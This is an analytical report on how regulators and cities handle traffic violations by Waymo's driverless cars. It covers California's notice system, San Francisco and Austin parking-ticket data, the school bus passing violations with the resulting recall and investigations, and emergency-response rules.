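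Suppose a software fault makes Waymo's cars turn illegally at a certain kind of junction once every 100,000 miles. At 33.3 million miles a quarter in California, they would make the mistake about 333 times every three months. If police saw one case in a hundred and reported every one they saw, they would write about three notices. Three officers in different cities would each think they had seen an isolated error. The DMV could notice that the violations were alike, ask the company to identify the other 330, and find out whether the cars were running the same software. If the officers had written tickets instead, the company would probably have received small fines and no investigation.

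Some evidence suggests that the state needed these reports. The transportation committee found in 2024 that San Francisco knew about many blocked roads and other incidents only because people had called 911, and that nobody had reported them to the DMV. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV learned from social media and the news about cars that had stopped and could not continue. Companies now have to report those stoppages.

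Manufacturers do not have to report traffic violations that no officer noticed, although their recordings might reveal far more violations than police see. Another 2024 bill, AB 3061, would have required them to report any traffic violation involving one of their vehicles to the DMV. Under the rules California adopted, the DMV may never learn of a fault that appears mostly late at night on quiet streets.

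Pooling also works only if the DMV examines the reports and is willing to act. Three notices in a quarter are easy to overlook, and by June 2026 the department had taken formal action against only two companies since it began allowing driverless cars. Pooling is a good reason to send every report to the DMV, but it does not explain the lack of a fine, because the legislature could have kept the April bill's citation and required police to send the DMV a copy.

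### How many notices police have issued

The DMV should have the best count of notices since July, because every notice a manufacturer receives is supposed to reach the department. The template sets a standard format for the details, so the DMV should be able to sort notices by company, place and type of violation. Matching notices to their outcomes would also require the department's investigation and permit records. Each police force would know only about its own notices, but its records could be checked against the DMV's. If a force had issued 20 notices after traffic stops and the DMV had received 15, five would be missing or still on their way.

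Neither the act's section on notices nor the two regulations require the DMV to publish the total number of notices. Doing so would not be a big change, since the department was already posting collision reports online in 2024. News coverage has not provided a total so far either. Maxwell's article, written four months after the rule took effect, explains how notices work and counts Waymo's parking tickets in detail, but gives no figure for notices. It is therefore hard to tell whether police use notices every day or hardly at all, or whether any notice has led a company to change its software.

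### The Interstate 280 encounter

In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes an incident on Friday 6 November 2026 that gives some idea of what police do when a robotaxi drives badly in front of them. The California Highway Patrol had closed lanes on Interstate 280 to clear debris, and its officers were holding traffic behind their patrol cars. A driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near them and paused. A patrol car swerved to block the gap, and the Waymo eventually moved back into the stopped lane.

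The officers apparently did not pull the car over, so they would have had to send any notice to Waymo and the DMV within 72 hours, by Monday 9 November. The highway patrol told NBC Bay Area that it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. It seems to have said this after the deadline, because Maxwell wrote on 11 November that the highway patrol had not yet commented. If the statement covered paperwork too, the highway patrol had not sent Waymo a notice.

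That is the most likely reading, but the highway patrol may have meant only that nobody had spoken to the company. Potter adds that there was no report of a citation, which does not rule out a notice. The date is also uncertain. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, puts the encounter early the following week, perhaps because the television station ABC7 shared the video on Tuesday 10 November. If Barmann is right, the deadline would also have been a few days later.

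If the officers did not write a notice, they may have had a good reason, because a notice has to identify an alleged violation. The highway patrol emphasised that the Waymo had broken off its manoeuvre and stayed behind the patrol cars, so an officer might reasonably have concluded that it had not completed a violation.

The DMV still cited the encounter when it barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), although it also relied on repeated incursions into construction zones. The department did not need a notice to start asking questions, because Section 228.44 allows it to question a company about a credible report on "publicly accessible platforms". By 17 November, the video of the encounter had more than 3.3 million views.

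## Parking tickets issued to robotaxi fleets

San Francisco's parking officers gave Waymo's driverless cars 589 tickets in 2024. A parking ticket goes to the registered owner, so the officer needs only a number plate. Brad Cesak of Austin's transport department told Axios that "it is more straightforward" to give a parking ticket to an automated vehicle.

To cite a driverless car for a moving violation in Austin, an officer has to write a sworn affidavit describing what the car did and submit it to the municipal court. Police had cited driverless cars this way only six times when Axios asked in mid-2026. A few parking offences, such as stopping in a wheelchair-accessible space, also require this slower procedure.

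### From the windscreen to the company

An officer puts the ticket under the wiper, as on any other car, and the robotaxi may then drive away with it. *Not Even Waymo Is Exempt From Getting a Ticket in Texas* (De Ita, 2026) describes an Austin rider's video of this happening while the rider was in the car. The rider thought the car had stopped legally and contacted Waymo, which reviewed its footage and said it would deal with the ticket.

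Waymo can find out about parking tickets without riders reporting them. Depot staff will presumably find most tickets when the cars come in. If they miss one, the company can look it up and print a copy through the San Francisco transport agency's *Pay a Parking Ticket or Transit Citation*. The agency's Fleet Program also sends a company one monthly invoice for all its vehicles. Maxwell reports that Waymo pays this way, so it would be billed even if the paper ticket were lost.

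The city publishes the offence and location of each citation about a day after receiving it, according to the City of San Francisco's *SFMTA* dataset. A company could use this data to find its problem addresses before the monthly invoice arrives, when its fleet might otherwise repeat the same illegal stop for weeks. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports that Waymo works with the Fleet Program on its parking problem. However, the agency describes the programme only as a way to pay, so Waymo's participation is not much evidence that it is changing where its cars stop.

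A robotaxi company has 21 days to protest a ticket in San Francisco. Under California law, unpaid tickets can block the renewal of a car's registration, and five or more can get the car impounded, according to the Los Angeles transport department (LADOT, 2025). Los Angeles stopped towing legally parked cars over unpaid tickets in 2022, after a federal court tentatively found the practice unconstitutional. A block on registration would probably worry the company more than the fine, because it could take a car out of service. Waymo says it pays valid tickets, so cities have had little reason to take either step.

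Cities already offered parking-ticket accounts to businesses whose fleets have human drivers. Washington, D.C., offers one to fleets of ten or more vehicles, according to the DC DMV's *Multi-Vehicle Fleet Ticket Service*. Under the NYC Department of Finance's *Fleet Program*, delivery companies pay less per ticket if they give up their right to a hearing. Robotaxi companies have therefore joined a system in which some businesses already treat parking tickets as a routine expense.

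### San Francisco's totals

The 2024 total comes from city data published by the Washington Post. Gazetteer SF obtained the later figures from the transport agency and published them in *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The table adds the fleet sizes reported at the time and the resulting number of tickets per car.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
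| Parking tickets | 589 | 4,178 | 4,131 |
| Tickets per day | 1.6 | 11 | 21 |
| Reported fleet | Over 300 | Over 800 (August) | Over 1,200 (September) |
| Tickets per car, at a yearly rate | About 2 | About 5 | About 6 |

Waymo's fines totaled $65,065 in 2024 and $957,008 from January 2025 to 17 July 2026. The average ticket was about $110 in the first period and $115 in the second, so nearly all of the increase came from a larger number of tickets. Waymo received just over 100 tickets a week on average in the second period, with about 80 a week in 2025 and about 145 a week in 2026.

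The most common offences also changed. Jalopnik's *Waymo Slapped With 589 Parking Tickets In San Francisco Last Year* lists 138 tickets for street cleaning in 2024, 124 for obstructing traffic, 77 for parking in a prohibited place and 74 for double parking. (A Carscoops article on the same data lists 134 for obstructing traffic.) From 2025 the most common offence was parking in a stand, which is kerb space for a particular type of vehicle, such as a tour bus. This offence accounted for 2,038 tickets, about a quarter of the total. The next most common were parking in prohibited spaces, obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes.

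Street-cleaning violations made up 23 per cent of the tickets in 2024 but were not among the five most common offences afterwards, so their share can't have been more than about 15 per cent. Waymo may have programmed its cars to avoid streets on cleaning days, or tickets involving stands may have grown so fast that the other offences' shares fell.

Many of the later tickets were issued at a few places. Electrek reports 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, which is about one a day for a year and a half. Another 369 were issued at 150 Beach Street, two blocks away, and 288 on Drumm Street in the Financial District. Together these locations accounted for 15 per cent of all Waymo's tickets in the city.

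### Tickets per car and per ride

Fleet growth explains only part of the increase in tickets. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of tickets rose sevenfold while the reported fleet grew less than threefold.

It is much less clear that the rate rose again in 2026. Ottenheimer (2026), in *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, a blog post hostile to Waymo, calculates that tickets per car rose from 5.2 a year in 2025 to 6.3 in 2026. The calculation uses a fleet of 800 for all of 2025 and 1,200 for the first half of 2026, but Waymo had fewer cars than that for much of both periods. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's figure of 829 cars in the area of a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025. If the average fleet was about 600 in 2025 and 1,000 in early 2026, both rough guesses, the rates would be about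 7.0 and 7.5 tickets per car, a difference too small to rely on. The fleet counts also cover the whole Bay Area, while the tickets come from San Francisco alone.

Tickets per ride would be a better measure, because each ride needs a place to stop at both ends. If half of the 357,000 weekly rides that Hubbard counted in California in September 2026 were in San Francisco, Waymo would get about one ticket for every 1,200 rides at 145 tickets a week. Whether that rate is higher or lower than in 2024 depends on how many rides each car gave. Tickets per car more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so tickets per ride also rose unless rides per car grew at least as much. That much growth seems unlikely, so tickets per ride probably rose in 2025. The evidence for 2026 could support either a rise or a fall.

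San Francisco issued about 1.2 million parking tickets in 2024, worth almost $119 million, according to heise's *Waymo*. Waymo received about one in 2,000 of them, and even its 2026 pace of roughly 7,500 a year would be well under 1 per cent of that total. The city has nearly 500,000 registered vehicles, so it issued about 2.4 tickets per vehicle, although some must have gone to visitors' cars. The average Waymo got about that many in 2024 and roughly three times as many by 2026. These averages don't adjust for use, and a robotaxi makes dozens of stops a day while a private car may stay in a garage.

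Taxis, ride-hail cars and delivery vans would make a fairer comparison, but their tickets are harder to count separately. A ride-hail driver usually works in a private car, so the ticket looks like any other driver's. A human driver who sees a parking officer coming can also drive off before getting a ticket. A robotaxi waiting for its passenger may stay where it is, so it could get more tickets than a taxi with the same stopping habits.

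Los Angeles gave Waymo only 75 tickets in 2024, according to NewsNation's *Robotaxis are racking up tickets in San Francisco*. In Houston, one resident complained to ABC13 that a Waymo stood on the same street for five days, left, and came back a week later (*City of Houston says it will start monitoring areas*, 2026). A city ordinance sets a 24-hour limit. Waymo said that its cars use public parking spaces between trips because driving around empty would add to congestion.

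### Austin's tow-away zones

Most of Waymo's parking tickets in Austin were for stopping in tow-away zones. The Wall Street Journal obtained city records showing $9,325 in parking fines since the company arrived in 2024. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* lists 64 tickets for tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. These add up to 86, not 83, even without a $519 ticket for stopping in a disabled space. Dnistran reports 63 tow-away zone tickets in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem*.

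The Journal, as quoted in an investors' forum post titled *Waymore has a Parking Ticket Problem*, reported that Waymo had paid $7,433 "across 83 different citations" and still owed $1,892 on 15 July 2026. The counts may differ because the 83 includes only tickets Waymo had paid. Whichever count is used, roughly three-quarters of the tickets were for tow-away zones.

The city gave Axios a much lower total of 20 Waymo parking tickets between November 2024 and the end of May 2026. The Journal's records start a little earlier and end a little later, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than 60 tickets, so the two requests probably covered different records. Most of the tickets Axios found were also for tow-away zones or unpaid meters.

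The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* argues that the cluster of 64 tickets shows a "system-level bug", because every car running the same software will misjudge the same kind of kerb. This is plausible, since the tickets may all result from the same software decision, whereas 64 human drivers would each have decided separately to stop in a tow-away zone.

Such a cluster could also have causes other than a bug. The company may have decided that a short stop in a tow-away zone is better than blocking a lane, in which case the software is working as intended. Parking officers may also patrol tow-away zones more often than other streets. Ottenheimer suspects something similar at 85 North Point Street, where a single officer could be walking the same block every morning and finding a Waymo there. One ticket a day does look like a routine, but the post has no evidence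 for this beyond the numbers.

The difference between Austin and San Francisco suggests that software explains only part of the number of tickets. Austin has about 200 Waymo cars. Even if the fleet has averaged half that size since 2024, each car got less than half a ticket a year on average, compared with six or seven in San Francisco. Waymo presumably runs much the same driving system in both cities, so much of the gap must come from how crowded the kerbs are and how many officers check them.

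The locations and times of the tickets would help distinguish between these explanations. If most of the 64 came from a few addresses, the likely cause would be a map error, and correcting it should end the tickets there almost immediately. If they came from many addresses but only during rush hour, that would suggest the cars were misreading signs with restricted hours. If the cars had recognised the restriction and stopped anyway, the cause would be company policy.

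A running total of tickets can't show whether the cars stopped using tow-away zones after the first few, but San Francisco's total was still rising in 2026. With 577 tickets at a single address, Waymo probably knew about the problem there. Keeping cars away from one stretch of kerb should be among the easier changes for the company to make. Los Angeles already asks Waymo to keep its cars out of particular areas during events (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*), although the city cannot confirm that the company always complies. Either Waymo has not made the change at North Point Street, or it has decided that stopping there is worth paying about $115 each time.

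### Stopping for passengers

Waymo's main defence is that the tickets are mostly for brief stops to let people in and out. Its spokesman Ethan Teicher told the Washington Post in 2025 that the cars take "the safest action available" during those few minutes, when many of the tickets occur. Waymo also says that its cars can recognise parking spaces and tell whether they are blocking traffic. But a car may still stop in a commercial loading zone if the only alternatives are a congested main road or a spot much further from where the rider needs to go. So at least some of the tickets result from a choice by the company rather than a detection error.

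Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, argues that San Francisco has so many parked cars that a robotaxi can hardly find a legal place to stop without leaving its passenger too far away. The city expects a taxi to stop within 12 inches of the kerb and to keep clear of bus stops, hydrants, driveways, red kerbs and bike paths. Herger proposes taking kerb space from private cars, which sit unused most of the time, and giving it to shared vehicles, but expects the city to "make a fortune" from robotaxi fines instead. Ottenheimer, who disagrees with Herger on almost everything else, also thinks the city has come to depend on the money. At the 2026 pace, the fines would come to about $870,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of the value of San Francisco's parking tickets in 2024.

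The argument about scarce kerb space is reasonable for a 30-second drop-off on a busy street, but it does not apply to a car parked between rides. One San Francisco officer ticketed a Waymo that had been in a street-cleaning zone for several hours, and no passenger's safety depended on its being there. Even a short stop can cause other people more trouble than it saves the rider. In Austin, according to Carscoops, a Waymo waited in a disabled space outside an elementary school for a passenger. Another reportedly blocked the entrance to a church's parking garage for more than five minutes during Sunday services.

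Waymo's cars delayed San Francisco's public transit by a total of more than two hours in 2024 by parking illegally or colliding with transit vehicles, according to agency data in The Washington Times (2025). That is not much for a large bus and tram network, but the number of tickets has since risen sevenfold. A robotaxi in a tour-bus stand may also force the bus to stop in the traffic lane, and the transit agency's figures would not include the resulting delay.

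*San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (Kucera, 2026), a reply to an article by a Waymo policy manager, argues that one of the world's most valuable companies should not get free use of streets that residents pay for. Herger and Kucera could both be right, since a city could create more passenger zones and charge fleets to use them. At present Waymo pays only when an officer tickets one of its cars. Ottenheimer puts the cost at $1.96 per car per day, less than the price of a nearby garage.

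Los Angeles has asked for information, partly to help it plan pick-up and drop-off zones. Rubio-Cornejo, who heads the city's transport department, wants companies to share where their trips start and end and how long the cars stand idle. The department can also send parking restrictions and street closures directly to companies through a digital system, the Mobility Data Specification. It uses the system for taxi permits but has no power to make robotaxi companies use it.

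## School bus violations in Austin and Atlanta

In Austin, a ticket for passing a stopped school bus reaches Waymo in much the same way as a ticket for parking in a tow-away zone. Texas drivers approaching a school bus must stop, and stay stopped, while it shows its stop signals, usually flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from the side. Waymo's robotaxis broke this rule about 25 times in Austin between August 2025 and March 2026. Cameras on the buses kept recording while the company changed its software, so the violations before and after a fix can be compared.

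### How a bus camera produces a ticket

Every bus in the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has several cameras. When they capture an apparent violation, the footage goes automatically to a contractor, BusPatrol, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Under a city ordinance, the vehicle's registered owner then receives the violation notice by mail. The registered owner of a Waymo robotaxi is Waymo LLC, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

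The vehicle's owner is liable here too, so nobody has to swear an affidavit about what the car did, as Austin's police must for other moving violations. Even without owner liability, the Texas rule on driverless cars would make Waymo responsible.

Georgia's position is less clear, though its statute probably makes Waymo the operator. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses nine times since May 2025, but it is unclear whether Waymo paid a penalty for any of these violations.

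Austin's cameras also catch human drivers. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the city's drivers had received more than 6,700 bus citations since August 2025 by the time Waymo's count reached 19. Waymo's violations were easy to overlook among so many, and district police found them by going back through the video after an incident in Georgia, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo was better placed to notice a pattern because it received the tickets for its own vehicles.

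### The Atlanta incident and Waymo's explanation

The Georgia incident happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A driverless Waymo came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus and halted. It then steered round the front of the bus, passing near students getting off, and drove away down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo said the bus had been blocking a driveway and its lights were not visible to the car, according to the TechCrunch article *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

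NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of that one case, which it had learned about from the media. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been others.

Waymo's engineers were already examining a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. Their diagnosis, given in the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves a conflict between two things the cars are meant to do. They should remain stopped for a school bus with its signals on, but they should also avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses.

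A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the driving system predicted what other road users would do. The system then sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path. The fix stopped the system from prioritizing clearing the path over staying still.

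Through its own monitoring, Waymo found the first known case, also on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. It is unclear whether this was the Atlanta car, which NHTSA says came to a stop. No citation followed. On 30 October a company safety committee approved an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks, or about 40 school days, after the first known case.

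The diagnosis explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for passes between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone recorded 19 passes between 19 August and 14 November, so at least seven either had another cause or were missing from Waymo's list. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the faulty release. The engineers had also noticed an increase in the rate of passes, which implies that some had happened before. Fully repairing the August fault would probably still have left some violations.

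### The district's request to stop at school times

Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), which reported 19 passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter. In one of them, a robotaxi drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

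In a letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Stopping for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, would have cost the company a good deal of business. The letter asked for an answer the same day.

Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped at those times or planned to, and whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

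Waymo agreed to the recall but did not agree to the pause Austin ISD had requested. When it announced the recall on 5 December, it said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then, the district had shown Waymo a video from 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* quotes the district as saying that a bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it. Austin ISD repeated its request in January, but Waymo continued to operate.

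The district could threaten legal action, but there was no permit it could withdraw. It apparently could not ask the state to restrict one either, because the Texas rules under which robotaxi companies register their fleets took effect only on 28 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's*, 2026).

Waymo argued that it should keep operating because its updated cars handled school buses better than people do. But in Austin that autumn, before most of the updates could take effect, Waymo's cars were probably ticketed more often per mile than other vehicles. Its roughly 200 cars received 19 tickets, about one for every ten cars. Other vehicles received 6,700, which would be the same rate per vehicle if there were only about 70,000 of them. A robotaxi averages around 1,000 miles a week on NHTSA's figures, perhaps four times as many as a private car,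 so the rates per mile would be equal if there were about 280,000 other vehicles. Austin has nearly a million people, plus commuters from outside, and probably has more cars than that on its roads.

The comparison is rough and gives little information about how the cars behaved after Waymo updated them. The district's request was still reasonable, because Waymo had finished the rollout only three days before the district's letter, too recently for anyone to know whether the violations had stopped. Keeping the cars parked during school runs would have prevented violations whether or not the new software worked.

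### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The most detailed account of a later violation is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements. It describes an empty Waymo that met a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

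The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. A fourth vehicle passed before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

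In this case the car had stopped correctly, then moved on because of a human assistant's answer. The November update dealt with cars that moved because the system classed them as blocking someone, so it would not obviously help a car that a human had told to ignore the signals. It might help to train assistants better, give them a clearer video feed, or prevent their answers from overriding a stop arm that the car's sensors have detected. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published these findings in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

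NHTSA had asked about this part of the system before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistant's involvement in a violation.

Outsiders cannot tell how often remote assistants make this kind of mistake. When Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies in February 2026, all refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo's California filings now give the total number of requests for remote help in the state, but not how many concerned school buses or how many answers were wrong.

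Waymo's work with the school district suggests that it also had trouble with the buses' lights. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the company tested its software on Austin ISD buses in December 2025. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, later told a Senate hearing that Waymo and the district were collecting data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to The Verge. He said Waymo was evaluating each incident and had already added some further fixes to its software.

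### Violations before and after the update

A Waymo passed another Austin bus on 25 March while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the agency found most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished its update.

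| Date | What happened | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software it later blames | Waymo |
| 22 September | A Waymo drives round a school bus in Atlanta | NHTSA |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation | NHTSA |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the update | Waymo |
| 20 November | Austin's schools count 19 passes and demand a pause | Austin ISD |
| 1 December | A Waymo passes an Austin bus after the update | Fox Business |
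| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles | Waymo |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus on a remote assistant's advice | NTSB |
| 14 January | Another Waymo passes a bus on a special-needs route | NTSB |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its investigation | Education Week |
| 25 March | Another pass in Austin | Talk 1370 |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens the recall query | Claims Journal |

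Waymo had updated all of its cars more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so the useful comparison is between the periods before and after the November rollout. The numbers of school days in the next table are estimates that count weekdays and leave out the usual holidays.

| Period | State of the update | Passes recorded in Austin | School days | Passes per five school days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
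| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Not yet installed | 14 | 56 | 1.3 |
| 6 to 17 November | Partly installed | 5 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | Complete | About 5 | 27 | 0.9 |
| 15 January to 25 March | Complete, with further fixes | At least 1 | About 45 | Unknown |
| 26 March to 6 November | Complete, with further fixes | None, according to Waymo | About 100 | 0 |

The third row is Ekbatani's total of 24 passes by mid-January minus the 19 in the district's letter. It could be off by one in either direction, because Education Week gives 23 and the district may not have included the 14 January pass in its total.

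Violations rose during the rollout, with five passes in eight school days compared with the two expected at the earlier rate. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, and with numbers this small the rise could be chance. After the rollout, the cameras recorded about five passes in 27 school days, compared with about seven expected at the earlier rate. That drop is too small to show that the update worked.

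A short period without violations would not have shown much either. If violations kept happening at random, about once every four school days, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of going eight school days without one. Waymo went only about four school days between the end of the rollout and the pass on 1 December.

Waymo says it has "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the recall query, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). At the autumn 2025 rate, Austin alone would have had about 25 passes in 100 school days. If Waymo's statement is right, the fall is far too large to be due to luck.

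The cause of the decline is harder to identify. Violations fell after the bus tests, the data collection and an unknown number of software changes, none of which has a public date precise enough to match against the violations. Waymo may also have changed what it tells its remote assistants. The November update could have removed one cause of the violations and left others for the later work to fix, but the counts are not enough to confirm this.

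Waymo's exposure to school buses also changed. The company was expanding in Austin in January 2026, when its service area reached 140 square miles, and it had 577 vehicles registered across Texas by late May. More cars encounter more buses, so the rate of violations per encounter could have fallen even if the total stayed constant. Some of the newer cars may also run different software. The recall query covers only the fifth-generation driving system, which is in about three-quarters of Waymo's own vehicles, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

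The best measure would be the number of passes per thousand stopped school buses the cars encounter. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Bot Mutiny found that the agency's November filing treats the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate even the number of passes.

NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update seems to conflict with Austin's figures, in which 19 of about 25 passes came before it. The agency was probably counting different things. It asked Waymo about any allegation the company knew of nationwide, whether or not there had been a ticket, and its filing lists only eight citations from Austin's schools, which might be just the later ones. Either way, the finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agency was looking at nearly a year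 after the update, while the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before it. Most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the cars were passing buses less often.

The finding does show that the update did not fix the problem completely. Waymo called its fixes sufficient on 5 December, four days after a robotaxi with the new software had passed a bus. The company had identified a real fault and may well have repaired it, but the rule requires the car to stop regardless of what might cause it to keep going.

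### What the violations cost

Each ticket in Austin was $300, so 25 would total $7,500. Waymo says it pays valid tickets, and under the city's ordinance neither the remote assistant in Michigan nor any engineer would have owed anything. When Waymo's committee approved the urgent update at the end of October, Austin's cameras had recorded at most 14 passes, or $4,200 in fines.

NHTSA could impose much larger penalties, though not for passing a bus. In its December letter, the agency warned that failing to answer its questions fully and on time could bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million. The penalty for one day's delay could have been nearly four times the total of Waymo's school bus tickets in Austin.

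### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB began investigating the Austin violations, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. No school bus was involved, and the federal agencies did not allege in their first accounts that the car had broken a traffic rule.

The child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour. NTSB investigators, describing video of the crash, say the car braked but struck the child near its front-right headlight. The child fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not need an ambulance. A remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came.

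NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. It was normal drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful human driver might have gone more slowly than 17 miles per hour in those conditions, or might have hit the child harder. Whether the car was cautious enough depends on how much care the situation called for, which a stop-arm camera could not determine.

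## Penalties for blocking emergency crews

A parking ticket costs the same whether the car was in the way for a minute or an hour, but a car blocking a fire engine can do more harm with every minute it stays there. A firefighter can tell a human driver to move, but if the car is a robotaxi, the firefighter has to reach someone who can move it. California has therefore started to regulate how quickly companies respond.

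### Incidents in San Francisco and Austin

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power across San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

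*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars. Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the area, so each stopped nearly twice on average.

People had to retrieve Waymo's cars at least 63 times, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo apologised and cited a surge in requests for remote assistance. The Assembly committee estimated that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but the power cut affected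 many at once.

Early in 2026, a gunman killed three people outside a bar in Austin. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a bystander's video showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance and other first responders. The car had been picking up a passenger near the scene (Axios, 2026). Local ambulance officials said the delay did not affect patients and that responders arrived within about 57 seconds, but the source for this is Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written news.

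### Deadlines since July 2026

The 2024 law that created the notice of noncompliance also set deadlines for helping emergency crews, effective 1 July 2026. A company running driverless cars must provide a free telephone line for emergency officials and have a person answer it within 30 seconds. Every car needs a two-way voice device so that an official standing beside it can reach a remote employee just as quickly. That employee must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

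Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area by sending an emergency geofencing message. They can identify the area by a street address, a junction or coordinates, and must state how long the restriction will initially last. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to giving that direction, so a company could comply while one of its cars was still stuck in front of a fire hydrant.

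These powers apply only to an emergency, which the law defines as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action. On 4 July, three days after the rules took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026). The show was planned, so it probably would not count as an emergency. Lurie wrote to the state that regulating for typical conditions was "no longer enough".

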